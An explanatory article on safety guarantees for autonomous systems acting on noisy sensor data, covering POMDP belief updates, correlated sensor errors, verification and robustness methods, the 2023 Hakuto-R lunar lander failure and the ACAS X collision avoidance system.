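# Safety guarantees for autonomous systems that act on incomplete information: aircraft, space robots and self-driving cars

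## Acting on a history of noisy sensor readings

An autonomous system is a machine that decides for itself what to do next, such as an aircraft collision avoidance system, a free-flying robot aboard a space station or a driverless car. Each must avoid physical harm while relying on sensors that give an incomplete and sometimes false picture of its surroundings. Radar readings fluctuate, low sun washes out camera images, and a parked van hides anyone standing behind it.

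To guarantee that an autonomous system is safe, engineers usually prove a statement about its decision rule, using a mathematical model of how the system moves, how its sensors err, and how other vehicles and people behave. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions. Much of the difficulty comes from the sensors. If the system always had the exact position of everything around it, keeping it safe would be a hard but familiar control problem. In practice it has only a record of past readings, so any guarantee about its behaviour depends on how well it interprets them.

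### What one alarm is worth

A hypothetical vehicle has a single obstacle detector. There is an obstacle ahead on 5% of road stretches. The detector sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 when there is an obstacle and 0.1 when there is none. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that there is an obstacle?

When the alarm goes off, the chance that there is an obstacle is 32%, even though the alarm detects 90% of obstacles. Out of 1,000 stretches, 50 have an obstacle, and 45 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 are clear, but 95 of those set it off too. So 45 of the 140 alarms are real.

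Now the detector takes a second reading of the same stretch. If it sounds again, an average of 40.5 of the 45 real cases remain but only 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so the probability of an obstacle rises to 81%. If it stays silent, 4.5 real cases and 85.5 false ones remain, and the probability returns to its starting value of 5%. The latest reading alone is therefore a poor basis for action, because silence leaves a 0.6% chance of an obstacle when it is the first reading and a 5% chance when it follows an alarm.

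### The formal model

The detector example has most of the parts of the standard model for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, according to a short history on the software repository R-universe, and operations researchers developed it and coined the acronym. The paper that carried it into artificial intelligence was Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They define a POMDP as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), and introduce a discount factor γ separately; R-universe counts γ as a seventh part. The seven are:

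- S is the set of states. A state is the facts about the system and its surroundings that determine what can happen next: here, whether there is an obstacle, and also the vehicle's position and speed.
- A is the set of actions, such as braking or driving on.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition model, the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores each action in each state. A collision gets a large negative one.
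- Ω is the set of possible observations, here "alarm" and "silence".
- O(o | s′, a) is the observation model, the probability of reading o when action a has led to state s′. The 0.9 and the 0.1 belong here.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means the machine receives only observations, not the state itself.

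What the machine can have is a belief, written b: a probability for each state, given all readings and actions so far. After action a and reading o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum first moves the old belief forward through the transition model, to account for changes between readings. The factor O then raises the probability of states that make the reading likely and lowers the rest. The denominator is the overall probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the first alarm, the sum leaves the belief unchanged because the obstacle does not move, and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.14, or 0.32.

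A robot can narrow down its position by combining its moves with its readings, even when most places look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and the goal on the third. The other three squares look identical, the robot is equally likely to start on any of them, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time. Not seeing the goal is also a reading, and after two of them the probability that the robot is on the easternmost square is 0.74, although no reading distinguished that square from the other two without the goal.

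A best guess with an error margin can leave out information that a whole probability distribution keeps. The same paper gives the example of a robot in an office building that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two gives a floor the robot is almost certainly not on, and picking the likelier one ignores the fact that the robot is lost, which may be the most important thing for deciding what to do.

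A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, or equivalently to each history of readings and actions. Its value is the total discounted reward that following it yields on average. The best policy has the highest value, but finding it exactly is feasible only for small problems.

### When two readings share a cause

A belief state summarizes a growing history of readings while staying the same size. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if it is "properly computed", further data about past actions and observations would tell the machine nothing more about the current state of the world. Computing it properly requires correct transition and observation models.

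The step from 32% to 81% assumed that the second reading errs independently of the first. If fog causes the false alarms and is still there for the second reading, the errors are not independent. In the extreme case, where the second reading can only repeat the first, the second alarm adds no information, so the correct belief is still 32%, but the computer's is 81%.

The textbook repair is to put the fog into the state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out, in a footnote, that a model whose observations depend on something further back can be converted to the standard form at the cost of more states. Say that fog covers one stretch in ten, lasts for both readings and always triggers the detector, while in clear air there are no false alarms and the detector catches an obstacle eight times in nine. A single reading then has precisely the error rates of the original detector, 0.9 and 0.1. The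 beliefs after two readings are another matter:

| Readings | Belief if errors are independent | Belief if fog causes the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Alarm, silence | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The last row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. A silent reading rules out fog, and without fog there are no false alarms, so the earlier alarm was real. The same two readings mean "nothing unusual" under one model and "certain obstacle" under the other. A manufacturer could not tell which model was right by measuring the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on separate occasions, even many thousands of times. It would need repeated readings under the same conditions.

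When several readings share an error, false alarms mostly cause needless braking, but missed obstacles are worse. If errors are independent, three readings in a row that show no obstacle lower the believed probability of one to about 0.00007. If mud on the lens makes the later readings repeat the first, the correct probability is still about 0.006, some eighty times higher. The calculation can't reveal this mistake, because the machine scores its plans with the same belief. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief gives the true probabilities because it comes from a correct model. When the model is wrong, that answer no longer applies, and the agent can score a plan highly merely because it believes the plan leads to good states.

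Some methods allow for uncertainty in the model itself. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning under partial observability with language models, describes treating unknown sensor parameters as part of the hidden state, so that the system gradually learns them from its readings. This makes the belief much larger. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) replaces fixed probabilities, such as those for an approaching aircraft's movements, with intervals. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026), Kraske, Ho and colleagues study how far the observation model can drift, through a worn sensor or lost calibration, before a given policy's value falls below a chosen threshold.

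All of these methods help when a detector's hit rate is 0.87 and the model assumes 0.9. Fog is harder to handle because after one false alarm the chance of another is 1.0, but the model assumes 0.1. A policy that could tolerate so large an error would hardly use the sensor at all. Adding parameters to the belief works only if one of them represents fog, so the designers have to anticipate it. *Belief-State Engine* says that "none of the guarantees survive" when the model is plainly wrong.

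### Acting in order to learn

A machine with a belief of 32% can slow down and look again instead of braking hard or driving on. In a POMDP, nobody has to program this as a special behaviour, because the value of a policy already includes the benefit of learning something before committing to an action. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since almost every action does some of both.

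Their illustration has become the standard toy problem. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, so listening is better. After one report the agent is 85% confident, but opening a door would still lose 6.5 points on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two reports, which raises the agent's confidence to 97%. If the reports are correct only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

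The agent's caution depends on the observation model. If the designer specified an accuracy of 0.85 but the true accuracy is 0.65, the agent still stops listening at a lead of two. It calculates a 3% risk of meeting the tiger, but the real risk is about 22%. If the errors all have the same cause, more listening does not reduce the risk. A second reading helps most when it could fail for a different reason than the first, for example because it comes from another angle or another kind of sensor.

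Robots face the same choice in more realistic settings. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes a car that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets across sooner as a result. It also describes a robot arm that uses its first few pushes on an odd-shaped object to find the centre of mass. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) studies a robot on a space-robotics test platform that does not know where it starts and can locate itself only by bumping into walls. It must reach a goal and keep out of a forbidden area. If it is too uncertain about its position, it can't confirm that it has reached the goal or ensure that it stays out of the forbidden area, so the paper treats information gathering as something "the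 problem itself demands" and not as an extra objective.

QMDP, a popular shortcut, calculates the value of each action in each state as if the state were visible, then averages those values over the belief. Lauri and colleagues explain that this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so the method assigns no value to acting just to gather information. It takes little computation and is often good enough, but it suits problems in which information arrives anyway and does badly when the machine has to act to get it.

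### Four kinds of assurance

People call a policy "safe" or "guaranteed" based on four quite different claims, and they often mistake one for another.

One kind of guarantee is a bound on expected performance. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) computes a lower limit on the value of an action by planning as if the robot ignored its readings at some steps, and an upper limit by planning as if it saw the true state at those steps. If one action's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, that action is the best one, and the planner can skip the rest of the calculation. "Safe" in the title means that skipping a round of planning does not change the choice of action, and does not refer to avoiding collisions.

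A bound of this kind assumes that the transition model, observation model and reward values are correct. If a collision loses 1,000 points and each minute saved earns 1, a policy that saves a minute on every trip and crashes once in 2,000 trips gains an average of half a point per trip. Raising the collision penalty helps, but someone still has to choose it, and the guarantee still applies to the average reward.

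A horizon guarantee instead bounds the probability of any failure during a whole period, such as a flight or a docking manoeuvre. It is easily confused with a bound that holds at each moment separately. Suppose a system keeps the risk below 0.1% in every second. Over an hour, the total risk could be up to 97% if the seconds are independent, or as little as 0.1% if the failures all occur in the same few runs. The per-second bound alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Vahs and colleagues offer their method partly to avoid relying on such moment-by-moment guarantees. They obtain a bound over a finite horizon using conformal prediction, a technique that turns past errors on comparable data into an error bound.

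Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, show that computing risk over a horizon requires more than a belief about the current state, because a robot that is in free space now may have hit a wall three steps ago. The belief must also include a yes-or-no variable for whether the system has stayed safe so far. Their estimate of the probability of staying safe approaches the true value from below, so its errors are on the cautious side. However, this accounts only for errors in the computation, and the method assumes that sensor noise is independent from one step to the next, which is not the case in fog.

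Worst-case proofs cover every execution of a system instead of averaging over them. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes verification as checking whether all (or most) executions satisfy a specification. The strict version either proves that they all do or produces a counterexample. The strength of verification is finding combinations of conditions that testing misses. The paper gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with three parts, each sensible on its own: a planner that drew the path, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the vehicle stray, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit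 further. The vehicle could end up stuck and stuttering in the middle of a junction.

For the obstacle detector, though, a strict worst-case proof is nearly useless. The detector can miss an obstacle any number of times in a row, so the only policy that avoids every collision is never to drive on. A useful proof needs a stronger assumption about the sensor, such as that it never misses an obstacle within 20 metres. The proof then depends entirely on that assumption being true. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues make a similar point about formal methods in general, writing that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system".

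Some guarantees combine probabilities with worst-case reasoning. *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues) calls a strategy p-safe if it reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least p. To compute such a strategy, the method lets an imaginary adversary pick the worst state that fits the current observation, while movements stay random. The resulting p may be lower than the true probability of success but never higher, so the guarantee still holds. The method assumes that the robot can observe its own position and is given the probabilities with which every other moving object chooses its next step. That might be reasonable for a delivery robot in a warehouse, but it is a strong assumption to make about pedestrians.

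The last kind of assurance comes from running the system and counting failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides this work into three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. The first task needs no probabilities, but a search that finds no failure proves little. The other two need a probability distribution over disturbances, drawn from expert knowledge or data. Testing has the advantage that it can use the actual software, including its bugs, whereas a proof may cover only a simplified description.

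Bounding a failure rate by counting failures takes many trials. A thousand independent trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials. Simulation makes that many trials easier to run, but the simulator needs an observation model to generate the sensor readings. If that model draws each false alarm independently, even three million simulated trips will not reproduce the way fog can cause many false alarms in a row.

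## Why guarantees are hard to compute and easy to lose

To guarantee that an autonomous system is safe, engineers have to compute a policy with a proven bound, make sure the model behind the proof matches the world, and state what "safe" means. Progress on one of these problems does little for the others. A faster algorithm may find a policy that avoids every crater in the model, but it can't account for a crater the model leaves out. In 2023 a lunar lander crashed because its software rejected correct altimeter readings.

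### How histories multiply

A policy needs an action for every history of readings the machine might meet, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The obstacle detector has two possible readings. If the vehicle can only brake or drive on, then over three decisions there are 14 possible sequences of readings (2 + 4 + 8) and 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies. Over ten decisions there are 2,046 sequences, and the number of policies has 616 digits.

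Planners don't have to compare policies one by one, because histories that lead to the same belief can share an action. For example, if errors are independent, an alarm followed by silence returns the vehicle to its original belief. But there are usually far too many beliefs as well. If a robot's moves sometimes fail and most places look alike, even a grid of 25 cells produces infinitely many beliefs.

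In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that deciding whether a finite-horizon POMDP has a policy that achieves a given expected cost is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is "complete" for the class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. The same decision problem can be solved in polynomial time if the machine can see the state.

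Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that probably no machine with polynomial memory and polynomial time per decision can carry out an optimal policy in general, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

The problem is undecidable when the horizon has no limit, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for deciding whether some policy succeeds with more than a given probability, and whether some policy earns more than a given discounted reward. A long enough finite calculation can still approximate the best discounted reward as closely as anyone needs, although no algorithm can settle every borderline case. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, everything after step 200 carries only about 0.0035% of the total weight.

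It is also undecidable whether some policy avoids all bad states forever with probability above a given threshold. However, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a policy exists, then one with finite memory exists. From any belief, either some policy is certain to stay safe from then on, or every policy runs at least a fixed minimum risk of failure within a bounded number of steps. A machine that never reaches a belief from which safety can be guaranteed keeps running that risk, so it eventually fails with probability one. All the probability of lasting safety therefore comes from runs that reach such a belief. A policy that remembers a long but finite stretch of history can capture as much of that probability as the threshold requires.

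In principle, a computer could check finite-memory policies one by one, in order of size. The search ends if it reaches a good policy, but it may go on forever if there is none, and no general method can always tell whether a good policy exists.

### Checking a controller is easier than finding one

A policy with finite memory is called a finite-state controller. It has a fixed set of memory nodes, and the current node and reading determine the action and the next node. The policy for the two-door tiger problem, for example, listens until one side leads by two reports, so it needs to store only the current lead.

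Checking a given controller is fairly easy because the controller leaves no choices open. The model gives the probability of moving from any pair of world state and memory node to any other pair. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair gives the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Twelve states and four nodes give 48 unknowns, and the computing time is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller.

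Chakraborty and colleagues use this difference in a method called CPLUS. A planner called DESPOT samples possible futures to suggest actions, and a learning algorithm generalizes these suggestions into a controller. Storm, a model checker, then tests the controller. A model checker is a program that computes such probabilities. Mistakes by DESPOT don't undermine the guarantee, because CPLUS returns a controller only after Storm has confirmed that it meets the threshold.

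In the worked example, a robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns and can sense only the colour of its cell. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot in place. The robot must avoid certain cells and stay on the grid, and the probability of it staying safe forever must be above 0.7. The planner's first move is to the right, and the simplest generalization is a controller with one node that always moves right. Storm finds that this controller fails the requirement and returns a counterexample in which four successful moves take the robot off the grid. This happens with probability 0.66, but the probability of becoming unsafe must be below 0.3. CPLUS then compares the controller with the planner's advice along that path. The planner would have moved up after three moves to the right, so the controller has to count its moves. The next version has four nodes. It moves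 right three times, then goes up and down between two safe cells, and it meets the requirement with a probability of 0.729.

The method is certain to finish if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and beats the threshold by some margin. Otherwise, the method may fail or never stop. The planner also discounts future rewards, while the safety target has no discount. In the experiments the discount factor was 0.95, so a failure 50 steps ahead counted for less than 8% of an immediate one. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that problems with long horizons may be sensitive to discounting. It makes a good controller harder to find, because the model checker still counts late failures in full.

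They compared CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's method, which explores beliefs up to a limit. Each run had at most 600 seconds. The table gives some of the results. In the grid problems, the robot starts in a random safe cell and can't tell the safe cells apart.

| Problem and required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Best probability found by Storm |
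|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grid with holes, 0.2 | 5 of 5 grids, 7 s | 5 of 5 grids, 0.01 s | 0 |
| 20 × 20 grid with holes, 0.5 | 0 of 5 grids | 4 of 5 grids, 0.01 s | 0 |
| Go right 50 times, then down, 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | none | 1.00 |
| Guess the missing card out of 5, 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | none | 0.85 |
| Guess the duplicated card out of 5, 0.5 | none | none | 0.51 |

No method is best on every problem. PAYNT is almost instant when a controller with one or two nodes is enough, but it usually fails when the task needs many. Storm explored millions of beliefs in the grid problems but had no safe way to continue from the beliefs where it stopped, so it could not guarantee anything. It did well in the card games, and CPLUS improved when it used Storm's suggestions, needing 47 nodes and 16 seconds for the missing card. CPLUS performs poorly when there are many different readings, which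 is a problem for any machine with a camera.

These problems are small, with at most 400 cells, and their safety targets are modest. A controller that stays safe with probability 0.5 would be of no use in an aircraft. Checking a fixed controller is feasible for much larger problems. In their work on sensor drift, Kraske and colleagues analysed a fixed controller with 47 nodes on a problem with 16,385 states in about half an hour. Their calculation was harder than a plain check because it covered a range of sensor models.

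### Saying what counts as safe

A model checker needs an exact definition of failure. Requiring a system to avoid every bad state forever is too strict for most machines. If every trip carries an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk of an accident, the probability of never having one over unlimited trips is zero, so no policy can meet any safety threshold above zero. A useful requirement covers either a fixed period or a task that ends the danger once completed, such as docking.

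The same definition is also too lax, because a car that never moves satisfies it. Adding a goal gives a reach-avoid objective, which requires the system to reach its destination without entering a bad state on the way. CPLUS can handle this objective only with a deadline, so Chakraborty and colleagues required the robot in the corridor problem to arrive within 100 steps.

Another option is to limit the expected number of steps the machine spends in unsafe states. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test robot moving among safe and unsafe cells, with later steps counting for less. Ignoring that discount, a limit of 0.1 allows, on average, one unsafe step in one run out of ten, or ten unsafe steps in a row in one run out of a hundred. The difference hardly matters if the unsafe cell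 is a patch of rough ground. But if it is a hot surface that damages the robot after five steps, the second policy damages the robot in one run out of a hundred, while the first never does.

No theorem shows which definition of safety is right. Someone has to decide which harms count and how they compare, and a system can be correctly proven safe under a definition and still cause a harm that the definition leaves out.

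### How far the sensor model can be wrong

Checking a controller also requires numbers for the sensor's errors, and those numbers can change after the check. Kraske and colleagues calculate how much the sensor can drift before a finished policy loses more value than the designers are willing to accept.

A single number, δ, bounds the error in the observation probabilities. Each probability may rise or fall by up to δ, as long as they still add up to one. With δ = 0.05, the obstacle detector's hit rate could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.15. The analysis assumes the worst combination within those ranges.

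A larger δ only gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case value can never improve as δ grows. The Robust Interval Search algorithm can therefore find the largest δ with an acceptable loss by repeated halving. It starts at δ = 0.5, calculates the worst-case value, moves to the upper half of the range if the loss is acceptable or the lower half if it isn't, and repeats. About 24 halvings locate this limit to within one ten-millionth.

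The difficulty of finding the worst case for each δ depends on what the adversary may do. In one version, the sensor's errors are fixed for each state and action, like those of a miscalibrated instrument. No polynomial-time method exists for this version unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the other version, the errors may also depend on the history. Kraske and colleagues prove that the adversary gains nothing by looking at more than the controller's current memory node. The worst-case errors can therefore be chosen separately for each node, and the calculation takes polynomial time. Since this adversary is stronger, the resulting δ is never too large for the fixed-error version, and designers can use it as a cautious estimate.

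The main example is a rover that can reach its target by a longer route or through a short corridor that may contain sand. The rover gets stuck in the sand unless the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures grain size and texture with noisy sensors before it chooses a route. The value of its policy is how often it reaches the target, minus a small penalty for taking the longer route. With an allowed loss of 20% over 50 steps, the algorithm returned δ = 0.2.

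Kraske and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations with the worst sensor model in that range. When the corridor was passable, the rover took the long route more often but still arrived. When it was impassable, the rover drove into the sand more often and got stuck. Both mistakes lower the same score, but only getting stuck ends the mission. An engineer who cares mainly about avoiding the loss of the rover should set a limit on that risk alone and rerun the analysis.

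A simplified rover whose sensors are right 99% of the time shows how the two adversaries differ. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should stay out of the corridor. If it correctly measures "large", a wrong texture reading of "smooth" sends it in. If it wrongly measures "small", the correct reading of "angular" sends it in. The stronger adversary can use the history, so it makes the texture sensor less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second. The weaker adversary can't do both because its errors are fixed. The effect is small here, since for an allowed loss of 10%, the limit is 0.101 against the stronger adversary and 0.108 against the weaker one.

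Some policies have very little room for error. In the tiger problem, keeping the loss within 5% requires a δ of at most 0.003, and a δ of 0.047 reduces the policy's value by 85%. A policy designed for a listening accuracy of 0.85 can therefore lose most of its value at 0.80. Its frequent gains of 10 points only slightly exceed its occasional losses of 100, so a few more mistakes eliminate the profit. In another standard problem, where a rover samples rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, even completely unreliable readings reduce the value by only 35%, because the rest of the reward doesn't depend on them. It would be hard to tell which kind of policy one has without such a calculation.

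The history-dependent version can represent fog that makes a false alarm repeat, which a fixed error rate cannot. But representing such fog requires a δ of 0.9, which few useful policies could tolerate. The method also assumes that a reading with zero probability in the original model stays impossible. Whatever the δ, it covers only changes in how often a sensor gives the readings that the model already allows.

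### When old readings stop mattering

Another way to handle long histories is to keep only the most recent part. Zaccaria and colleagues treat the last l actions and l + 1 readings as the state, which turns the problem into one that standard methods can solve. This works only if older readings no longer matter much, and their proof assumes a precise version of this condition, called uniform filter stability.

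Take two machines with different histories and therefore different beliefs, b₁ and b₂. Let both perform the same action and receive the same reading, which changes their beliefs to b₁′ and b₂′. The assumption is that there is a number κ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of histories and every action and reading,

‖b₁′ − b₂′‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b₁ − b₂‖

The bars stand for the largest difference between the two beliefs' probabilities for any event. If κ is 0.5, every shared reading at least halves the disagreement, and after ten readings less than a thousandth of it remains.

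Under this assumption, cutting off the history changes a policy's expected reward and expected cost by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer, but the number of possible windows grows geometrically. The test problem of Zaccaria and colleagues is a 7 × 7 grid with five readings and four actions. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, chosen here for illustration, the window must include eleven actions to bring the bound below 0.1, where the maximum total reward is 10. There are about 10¹⁵ such windows. In the experiments, performance improved as the window grew. Shorter windows may do well in practice, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much about them.

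The assumption can also be false, as it is for the obstacle detector with independent errors. A vehicle that has received one alarm has a belief of 32%, and one that has received an alarm followed by silence has a belief of 5%. If both now receive another alarm, their beliefs rise to 81% and 32%, and the gap between them grows from 27 to 49 percentage points. If silences and alarms then alternate, the gap switches between 27 and 49 points indefinitely, because the obstacle stays where it is. Zaccaria and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for the assumption to hold, which is roughly that the state changes randomly enough compared with how much the readings reveal. Old information about a drifting boat soon goes out of date, whereas old information about a wall, a broken sensor or a crater does not.

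Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all the policies the learning algorithm tries during training. Any single policy, including the final one, may exceed the safety budget.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and published an account of the failure a month later. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than one metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was actually about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

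ispace traced the error to the moment when the lander flew over the rim of a crater. The ground there dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement was correct. But the onboard software compared each measurement with the altitude it expected, and the gap was larger than its designers had allowed for. It classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored its data from then on. ispace had included this filter deliberately, to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke.

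Either a broken altimeter or a drop in the ground can cause a sudden jump in measured altitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altimeter has a 0.1% chance of failing in this way during the approach, and that either cause would produce the same jump. If the model contains no cliff, the altimeter must be broken. If the model includes even a 1% chance of a cliff on the route, there is about a 91% chance that the altimeter is right. The same reading leads to opposite conclusions depending only on the terrain in the model. An analysis of small changes in sensor accuracy would have missed this problem, because the reading was correct and the software treated it as impossible.

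Rejecting the altimeter also kept the lander from correcting its mistake, because after the crater rim no altitude measurement could change its estimate. Removing the filter would have left the lander vulnerable to a real altimeter fault. A less drastic design might have kept comparing the rejected readings with the lander's motion. This check could distinguish a working altimeter from many kinds of broken one, because over level ground a working altimeter's readings fall at the rate the lander descends.

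The terrain was unexpected because ispace had changed the landing site after February 2021, when it completed the critical design review, the formal check of a project's detailed design. The company ran many landing simulations before the flight, but it later concluded that they did not adequately include the terrain along the route to the new site. More simulations of the same kind would not have helped, because the change of site had altered an assumption behind every earlier test. Those tests needed repeating with the crater in the model.

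## ACAS X: collision avoidance computed from a probabilistic model

Large airliners carry a computer that tells pilots how to avoid a collision when air traffic control and their own lookout have failed. The current system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, which the United States has required on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. Its intended successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X, chiefly at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a POMDP and computed the responses in advance. The calculation optimizes the policy for a simplified model and does not bound the risk of collision in real traffic, so the evidence for ACAS X comes mostly from simulation.

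### Written rules and computed tables

Both systems give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory prompts the pilots to look for a nearby aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in response to that advisory alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Pilots train to obey resolution advisories immediately, according to Wagner (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

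TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It calculates their distance and closing speed from the replies, then estimates the time until the closest approach. For example, two aircraft three nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots have 30 seconds. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives alert thresholds from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, and further thresholds for the expected miss distance. The TCAS II specification sets out the rules in 744 pages of diagrams and parameters.

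ACAS X replaces the rules that choose an advisory with a table of scores. It also uses more data, combining transponder replies with ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position at least once a second. A tracking module turns these readings into a probability distribution over where both aircraft are and how they are moving. A second module looks up the score of each possible advisory and picks the one with the highest score. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means no action is needed.

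ACAS X is a family of systems. This table lists the variants described in *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, a June 2026 news report from the aviation publication AIN, and in The Air Current, another aviation publication.

| Variant | Aircraft | Who acts on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large aeroplanes | Pilots on board, by climbing or descending |
| Xo | The same aircraft in special operations, such as closely spaced parallel approaches | Pilots on board |
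| Xp | Smaller aircraft that only listen for ADS-B signals | Pilots on board |
| Xr | Helicopters and other vertical-lift aircraft | Pilots on board or remote pilots, by vertical or horizontal manoeuvres |
| Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Remote pilots or an autopilot, by vertical or horizontal manoeuvres |
| sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Remote pilots or an autopilot |

*Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes Xu as a system for "remotely piloted or autonomous" aircraft. Xu therefore also gives earlier guidance for staying well clear of other traffic, which pilots on board normally do by eye.

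### What the model contains

*Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, by Bai, Hsu and colleagues, describes the state of two aircraft with 12 variables: three coordinates, a heading, a horizontal speed and a vertical speed for each. The horizontal speeds stay constant during an encounter, so ten variables change. Dividing each of those into only ten levels would produce ten billion states.

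ACAS Xa avoids this by reducing the horizontal geometry to a single number, the time left until a possible collision. Stroeve lists relative altitude and the vertical rates as the other main state variables. This works for a system that gives only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu also has to handle turns, and a combined table would have been too large to compute, so its designers solved the vertical and horizontal problems separately. Each table may give a good manoeuvre, but the two together are not guaranteed to make the best manoeuvre in three dimensions.

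The transition model has to predict how pilots respond as well as how aircraft move. The optimization uses a probabilistic model of the pilots' response, while simulation studies usually start from a standard pilot defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The standard pilot reacts to a first advisory after 5 seconds and then changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. With this pilot, a level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 210 feet in the 15 seconds after the advisory. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the aircraft gains about 85 feet, which is less than the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC.

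Engineers also need realistic encounters to test a design. They draw these at random from a statistical encounter model, fitted to radar recordings, that covers such things as speeds, turns, climb rates and how close the aircraft pass. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues drew 15,000 encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data for *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, an early study of the ACAS X approach. There were too few radar observations of uncrewed aircraft to build a similar model for them, so the developers of ACAS Xu used encounters between crewed aircraft. It is still unclear how well those encounters represent drones that circle over one spot or fly slowly.

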